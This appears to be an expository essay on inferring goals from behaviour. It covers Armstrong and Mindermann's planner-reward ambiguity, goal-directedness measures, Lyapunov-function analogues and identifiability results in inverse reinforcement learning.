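Armstrong and Mindermann examined Occam's razor for the harder case of a person whose actions don't always serve what they want. Their observer knows the person's policy π completely and wants to split it into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. Any reward fits with some planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

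They expected readers to answer that the simplest pair should win, so they looked at how simple some absurd pairs are:

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Follows π whatever the reward | Wants nothing |
| 1 for every action in π, 0 for all others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| −1 for every action in π, 0 for all others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Hates everything they do, and always does it |
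| −R, where (p, R) is any pair that fits | Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as p does | Wants the opposite of R, and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the first three rows degenerate. From any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program turns the policy into a degenerate pair. So for every pair (p, R) that fits,

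K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The simplest pair can also be converted into the degenerate pairs by a short program, so the degenerate pairs are always within a few bits of the minimum complexity. The pair in the last row can be obtained from (p, R) by changing two signs, so its complexity is within a few bits of that of (p, R). The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which such conversions are short. They would not hold for a language in which the program "0" outputs the correct pair, but only someone who already knew the correct pair could design that language.

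They illustrate reversed rewards with a game of poker. Alice, who has a full house, calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confident play that his hand is stronger. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and calling is the right move under both.

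Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalising running time seems to count against the greedy pair in the second row, because its planner has to run the policy once per available action to find the one with reward 1. But a slightly longer planner can detect a reward of this form and run the policy only once. Counting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and counting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but one can then divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

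The other half of their argument is a conjecture that a pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also depends on judgements that could have been different. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

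### What carries over to Lyapunov functions

A metric and a Lyapunov function are like a planner and a reward in that it takes both to produce the motion. The argument about description length also applies here. Every pair that fits determines the equations of motion, and a fixed procedure constructs a pair from those equations, so the constructed pair's description is at most a constant longer than the shortest one.

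The reward of zero has no equivalent here, because a constant V has no slope and would describe a system that never moves. The sign ambiguity is also absent. Reversing the signs of both G and V leaves the equations unchanged, since −(−G)⁻¹∇(−V) equals −G⁻¹∇V. But −G would give every step a negative squared length, so it isn't a metric, and −V rises along every orbit. The definition of a Lyapunov function therefore rules out the reversed pair for a stable system, whereas ruling it out for a person requires assuming that people generally try to get what they want.

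The conjecture about reasonable pairs has no clear equivalent, because people have few intuitions about which metric is reasonable. But the correct pair for a physical system can still be one that isn't the simplest. The bead with z' = −z, for example, moves the same way whether its liquid is uniform or thicker on the right. The uniform liquid has the shorter description, but choosing it would be a mistake if the liquid weren't uniform. It may be a good bet because many liquids are uniform, but then the evidence for it comes from experience with liquids.

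### Whether the intended pair is the shortest route

Critics of Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, but deny that these pairs are therefore simpler than the intended pair, the one that people would recognise as correct. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest way to generate a person's policy may be to write down their actual planner and reward and apply the planner to the reward. In that case a degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer, so Occam's razor favours the intended pair. The evidence about anchoring and culture shows that the intended pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, and only the difference in their complexity matters. The critics also point to physics, where few people distrust simple laws just because one could replace the laws and initial conditions of the universe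 with a list of everything that ever happens and a law that reads out the list.

The best answer starts from the fact that an intended pair determines the person's biases, meaning how far their action in each state falls short of what would serve them best. The first two degenerate pairs imply no shortfall in any state. A program for the intended pair therefore produces both the policy and a large table of biases, so it must be longer than the shortest program for the policy unless some short program can compute the table from the policy. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding such a program, which Armstrong and Mindermann count as evidence that none exists.

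The failure to find a practical method is weak evidence that no short method exists. If the critics are right, a program only a few lines long could try every program of the right length until one generates the policy, then read the planner and the reward off that program. It would take far too long to run. Nobody has shown whether the shortest program for human behaviour contains a planner and a reward.

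The problem of the sign remains even if the critics are right. A saving of ten bits makes a pair about a thousand times more probable, so a few bits could be enough to choose between a pair and its reverse, but they may favour the wrong one. For example, a person who eats to avoid being hungry can be described as "picks the action with the lowest score, where the score is hunger" or as "picks the action with the highest score, where the score is minus hunger". The first description is shorter, but if the score is a reward, it implies that the person wants to be hungry and always picks the action that makes them least hungry.

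### Simplicity with a known planner

Simplicity is much more useful to an observer who already knows the planner than to Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Shehab and colleagues assume an agent with an entropy bonus, known transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps, and allow the reward to change over time. Without further assumptions, letting the reward change makes the ambiguity worse, because the observer can choose a new value for every state at every step.

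They try two preferences for simple rewards. The first is for rewards that change as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting reward is unique. The second preference is for rewards built from as few features as possible, such as "being at home" and "being near water", in proportions that vary over time. This amounts to finding a low-rank matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so they use a standard approximation and minimise the sum of its singular values.

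They tested the first method on agents that moved around a grid of 25 cells for 50 steps while their rewards changed five times. With the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With policies estimated from samples, it needed an enormous amount of data:

| Number of recorded paths | Changes found, out of 5 | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
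| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect, and guessing would score about 0. With less data, the method found fewer changes because a simpler reward was enough to explain the data.

In the other experiment, the agent's reward combined a home cell and a water cell in changing proportions, and the method recovered both features. The learned reward also worked in new surroundings. Shehab and colleagues computed the best policy for it in a grid with barriers and in one with cells that are hard to leave, then measured how well these policies predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the average log-likelihood was −1.2516 for the learned reward, −1.2495 for the true reward and −1.3236 for the better of two earlier methods. In the other grid, the corresponding values were −1.2438, −1.2223 and −1.2778.

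These successes depend on assumptions that could be false. An agent whose tastes drift a little at every step would violate the first preference, but the algorithm would still return a reward with as few changes as possible. In a stable system, which has only one action in each state, a reward of zero at every step satisfies both preferences, since it never changes and needs no features.

### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

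If the equations of motion are shorter than any objective that explains them, one may ask why the system should have an objective at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) separates the question of which goal a system is optimising from the question of how far we can see it as optimising one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the latter into a comparison of descriptions. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues, and calculate

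P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d adds up, over all devices, the probability that the device would behave as the system did, weighted by 2^(−length of the device's description). M_g does the same for goals, assuming that an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal most of the time and makes random mistakes otherwise. If the shortest device that predicts the behaviour perfectly takes 10 bits, the shortest such goal takes 16, and nothing else fits, the probability of an agent is

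2^(−16) / (2^(−16) + 2^(−10)) = 1/65

Three examples borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrate this view. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is easiest to describe by its goal of winning, since the alternative is a huge list of numerical weights.

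In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, and an agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. They still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. But all four goals had equal weight, so the experiments don't test weighting goals by their length.

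Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with that idea. If any program can count as a device, one of the devices is a planner with the goal built in. Describing an agent as a device is then longer than describing it as an agent by at most the length of the planner, so simplicity can favour the agent description only by a limited amount. Penalising devices for running time removes this limit, but agents' planning time is not penalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest changing the weight on goals to 2^(−2 × length). Whether a system counts as an agent then depends on the penalties the investigator chooses.

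A stricter proposal from agent foundations asks for a goal that is much shorter than any policy that achieves it equally well. Up to a term for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, a policy scores at least g if there is a goal U such that

K(π') ≥ K(U) + g

for every policy π' that does at least as well on U. Rewarding the system for whatever it does earns no credit, because that goal is as long as the policy. In one version the lengths include a charge for computing time, since "find the best policy for U" would otherwise be a policy hardly longer than U itself. A strong go player could score highly, because the rules for winning are short and playing well takes either a great deal of stored detail or a great deal of calculation. In the controlled version of the example system, the whole policy is to push by −2y. No goal is much shorter than that, so the system scores about zero.

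## Which further observations would separate the candidates

The example system, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, has several candidate objectives. The table compares one from a mathematical construction, one from a mechanism in which equal random kicks disturb x and y, and one from a preference for short formulas.

| Candidate | Formula | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (1, −1) | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
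| Future squared distance | 0.5x² + 1.33xy + 1.58y² | 3.42 | 0.75 | (1, −1) |
| Equal-noise quasipotential | 0.18x² − 0.48xy + 1.32y² | 1.02 | 1.98 | (1, 1) |
| Short formula | x² + 3y² | 4 | 4 | Neither |

All the candidates decrease along every orbit, so recording the undisturbed system for longer can't eliminate any of them. Getting evidence against a candidate requires changing the system or its surroundings and making an assumption about what stays the same.

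### How much depends on the choice

Even measuring how well the system is doing requires choosing a candidate. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring an optimising process by how small a target it hits. The target is the set of states that rank at least as high as the outcome, and the optimisation power in bits is the number of times the set of all states must be halved to get down to the target's size. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits, according to *How to measure optimisation power*, which also raises the question of what a million random tries means. For the example system, let a random try be a point drawn uniformly from a square of area 100 centred on the resting state.

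Under a quadratic candidate ax² + 2bxy + cy², the states at least as good as one with value v fill an ellipse of area πv/√(ac − b²). For x² + 3y² at (1, 1), that area is 7.26, or 7.3% of the square, which gives 3.8 bits. Here are the scores if something stops the system early:

| Candidate | Bits at (1, 1) | Bits at (1, −1) | Bits gained from (0, 1) to (1, ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future squared distance | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
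| Equal-noise quasipotential | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| x² + 3y² | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The last column compares two states on the same orbit. The system improves between them under every Lyapunov function, but the size of the improvement varies fourfold.

Rescaling a candidate doesn't change these scores, because they use only its ranking of states. Quadrupling the square's area adds 2 bits to every score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged. An uneven distribution could change the differences too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this choice of distribution explicit as a default distribution, which can represent what one would expect if nobody acted. If nothing stops the system, it converges to the origin, where the score is infinite under every candidate.

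### Holding a variable still

Suppose we hold x at 1. The rule for y doesn't involve x, so y still shrinks to 0 and the system settles at (1, 0). But on the line x = 1, future squared distance is lowest at y = −0.42 and the quasipotential is lowest at y = 0.18. As the system settles from those points, future squared distance rises from 0.22 to 0.50 and the quasipotential rises from 0.14 to 0.18. The remaining candidate, x² + 3y², is lowest at y = 0, so it is the only one that always falls.

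Requiring one function to work for both the original system and the altered one eliminates two of the candidates. The third, x² + 3y², passes, but so does x² + ky² for every other k above 2. The requirement also leaves open whether (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally good. A function that equals x² + 3y² above the x axis and x² + 5y² below it also passes, since no motion crosses the axis, and it gives the two states values of 4 and 6.

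Now let somebody grip y at 1 instead. Then x' = −x + 4, and x settles at 4. On the line y = 1, x² + 3y² is lowest at x = 0, so it fails as well. In fact no quadratic function passes both tests. Holding x rules out any xy term, while holding y requires one, to put the lowest point at x = 4y. But the function

|x − 4y| + 5|y|

falls along every motion of the original system and of both altered ones, whatever values we hold x and y at. When x is fixed, 5|y| falls at the rate 10|y|, and |x − 4y| can rise at no more than 8|y|. When y is fixed, |x − 4y| shrinks at a rate equal to its own size.

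These interventions even determine the order of (3, 0) and (0, 1.5). If we start at (0, 1.5) and hold y fixed, x rises towards 6. If we then release y and hold x fixed when x reaches 3, the state converges to (3, 0). Any function that falls during both stages is lower at (3, 0) than at (0, 1.5), so (3, 0) is the better state. This ranking assumes that the same function applies whichever variable we hold, but it doesn't require a unit of measurement, noise or a preference for short formulas.

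A function that falls along the motions of several systems is called a common Lyapunov function. Adding a system can only shrink the set of such functions or leave it unchanged, and those that remain rank p above q whenever some sequence of the systems' motions leads from p to q. This is why the Markov order ranks so many distributions of the crowd. Adding the system x' = −x, y' = −y eliminates no positive definite quadratic, because they all fall along its orbits. But if one system leads from (0, 1) to (1, ¼) and a second stable system leads back, no common function exists, because it would have to be lower at each state than at the other.

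If no candidate function survives, the assumption that one function covers both situations was wrong, but it can also be wrong when some survive. If somebody puts a thermostat's sensor in ice water, the thermostat heats the room far beyond its setting. An observer who insisted on one function for behavior with and without the ice water would have to reject the most obvious objective, the room's distance from the set temperature. The ice water stops the mechanism from serving that objective. Holding y at 1 may do something similar to the example system. It moves x from 0 to 4, which could mean that the system prefers 4 or that it fails to cope with an unusual obstruction.

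We could instead assume that the running cost carries over, rather than its total. With x held at 1, the x term in squared distance is constant, so only the y term differs between starting points. It gives a total of y²/4, which is lowest at y = 0, so future squared distance now passes. But x² + 3y² now fails. Its running cost is 2x² − 8xy + 12y², and with x held at 1 the total, relative to the cost of resting, is 3y² − 4y, which is lowest at y = ⅔ rather than at rest. If we assume that the noise carries over, the altered system has the quasipotential y², which is also lowest at rest. Each candidate therefore passes if we hold fixed what its defenders consider fundamental.

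### Watching an agent in several environments

Researchers who infer rewards assume that the reward carries over, while the value of each state changes with the surroundings. This is more informative when the system can re-plan. Take the three controllers that all produce the example system's motion with the push −2y. Suppose that somebody cuts the link through which y drives x, so that x' = −x, and that the controllers with a stored cost know this and recalculate:

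| What the controller stores | Push after the link is cut |
|---|---|
| The number 2 | −2y |
| (x − 2y)² + F² | 0.67x − 2y |
| ¼x² − xy + 4y² + F² | 0.17x − 2y |

At (1, 0) the controllers now push differently, and nobody had to open their memories to find out.

A change in patience can reveal as much as a change in surroundings. Recall the agent that stays in A 80% of the time and leaves B 80% of the time when its discount factor is 0.9. Suppose we could also watch it when it ignores the future entirely, so that only the immediate reward affects its choices. The rewards that fit its earlier behaviour make very different predictions:

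| Reward that fits the earlier behaviour | How often the agent now stays in A |
|---|---|
| Both values are 0 | 80% |
| Values are 0 and 10 | 99.997% |
| Leaving pays 0 | 67% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 50% |

The new percentage gives the difference between the old values of A and B, which determines the reward up to an added constant. The agent's behaviour in B provides a check, because under any of these rewards the agent should now leave B exactly as often as it stays in A. If it doesn't, no single reward fits both observations.

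Cao and colleagues prove the general version for agents with a known entropy bonus and a reward that depends on the state and the action. If two such agents share a reward but differ enough in their environments or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. In a test with 10 states and 5 actions, the rewards inferred from the policy for a discount factor of 0.95 were wrong, even though they reproduced that policy almost perfectly. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

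*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition, checkable by computer, for whether two experts' environments differ enough to identify their shared reward. With n states and k actions, each expert has n unknown values, one for each state. Both experts' formulas must give the same reward for every state and action, which yields nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. A constant shift always remains possible, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

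With one action there are only n equations, which is too few whenever there is more than one state. Adding experts doesn't help, because each adds n equations and n unknowns. We therefore can't recover a stable system's reward this way, however many altered versions we observe.

Agents with choices can face a milder form of this obstacle. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts identifies the reward if part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. A sailor who enjoys windy days can't show it by how they sail, since no manoeuvre changes the weather. One of the paper's examples is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. The model has 400 states, and with two experts the equations had rank 552 instead of the 799 required for identification. When the researchers assumed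 that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the behaviour of the same two experts was enough to determine all three weights exactly.

An observer who can design the environments may need only a few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. No experiment can reveal the scale or zero point of this reward, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, but Amin and Singh show that suitable experiments can remove all other ambiguity.

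The method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. The agent then chooses between getting each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches shows where the state's value lies between theirs. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough.

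A real experimenter can't rearrange the world so freely. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only place walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, it was 0.97 at best. The best single maze left an error of more than 5.

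Variety is also needed when people convey a reward by correcting or comparing behaviour. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every route through a maze crosses as many grey squares as white ones, feedback about the routes reveals only the sum of the two colours' rewards. Adding feedback from a maze with different proportions separates the two rewards.

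Larian and colleagues generated 50 grids and held back 10 for testing. Their method chose a few complementary grids and gave feedback there, and the resulting reward produced optimal behaviour in all 10 held-back grids. In a second set of environments, which contained lava, the method came close to optimal behaviour. The same amount of feedback spread at random did worse in both sets. But the teacher in these experiments already knows the reward, so the results show how efficiently someone can pass on a known reward, which is easier than discovering it.

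Another agent can also be part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Suppose a ranger divides the time equally between two sites, and a poacher always gets 1 from the southern site. The northern site might pay the poacher 4 when unguarded and −2 when guarded, or 2 and 0. Either way it pays 1 on average, so the poacher is indifferent between the sites under both rewards, and the ranger could keep this patrol for years without learning which is correct. If the ranger spends 90% of the time in the north, the averages become −1.4 and 0.2, and the poacher's choices will differ.

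Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method based on observing a single fixed pair of strategies can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, even with infinitely many observations. When the leader varies its strategy to probe the follower, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The proof assumes a follower with known noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

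All these methods require a model of how the agent turns rewards into choices. If the agent has unknown biases, observing it in more environments may not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planner-reward pairs can fit its behaviour in every one.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Often nobody needs to remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce and g(R) for whatever somebody wants to calculate from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

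f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂, so the same ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. The test also works for Lyapunov functions, with the equations of motion as the data. If the aim is to predict where the example system will be in an hour, the equations give the answer and no candidate is needed. If the aim is to compare (0, 1) with (1, ¼), every candidate gives the same answer. The optimization power at (1, 1) fails the test.

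Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) observe in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work on rewards aimed only to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments it presented. Any reward that fits the behaviour is enough for that, but it may fail once the environment changes and the agent adopts a new policy. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour couldn't show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust recount how economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and calculated how they would respond to others. The economists found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

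A reward inferred in one environment can be badly wrong in another. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the next state. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or 100 and −92 fit the behaviour equally well, because each pair averages 4. If the environment changes so that the first outcome is certain, the action's expected reward becomes 4, 8 or 100, depending on the pair. They prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected reward that an observer has learned could be anything. The result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action, which Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues studied.

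Potential shaping is less dangerous if we write it using the actual next state and keep the discount factor the same. We could then never identify the potential by changing the environment alone, but we wouldn't need to know it just to predict behaviour in the new environment.

Rolland and colleagues show that a reward that fits two experts yields the best policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow the class of rewards any further. In one experiment, agents crossed a grid while a random wind blew them off course. Because the wind was exogenous, no number of experts could identify the reward. After four experts with different wind patterns, additional experts gave no new information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the right policy for a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

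Predicting an agent's behaviour is not enough to act on its behalf, because doing so may require choosing between states that the agent itself never chooses between. If the agent is a person, one can ask them to compare options. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step exactly, if the person's mistakes follow a known pattern in which errors are more common when the options are closer in value. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal less, since they give only the order of the options. The example system can't make such comparisons, so an engineer who has to restart it at (1, 1) or (1, −1) must choose based on what the system is for.
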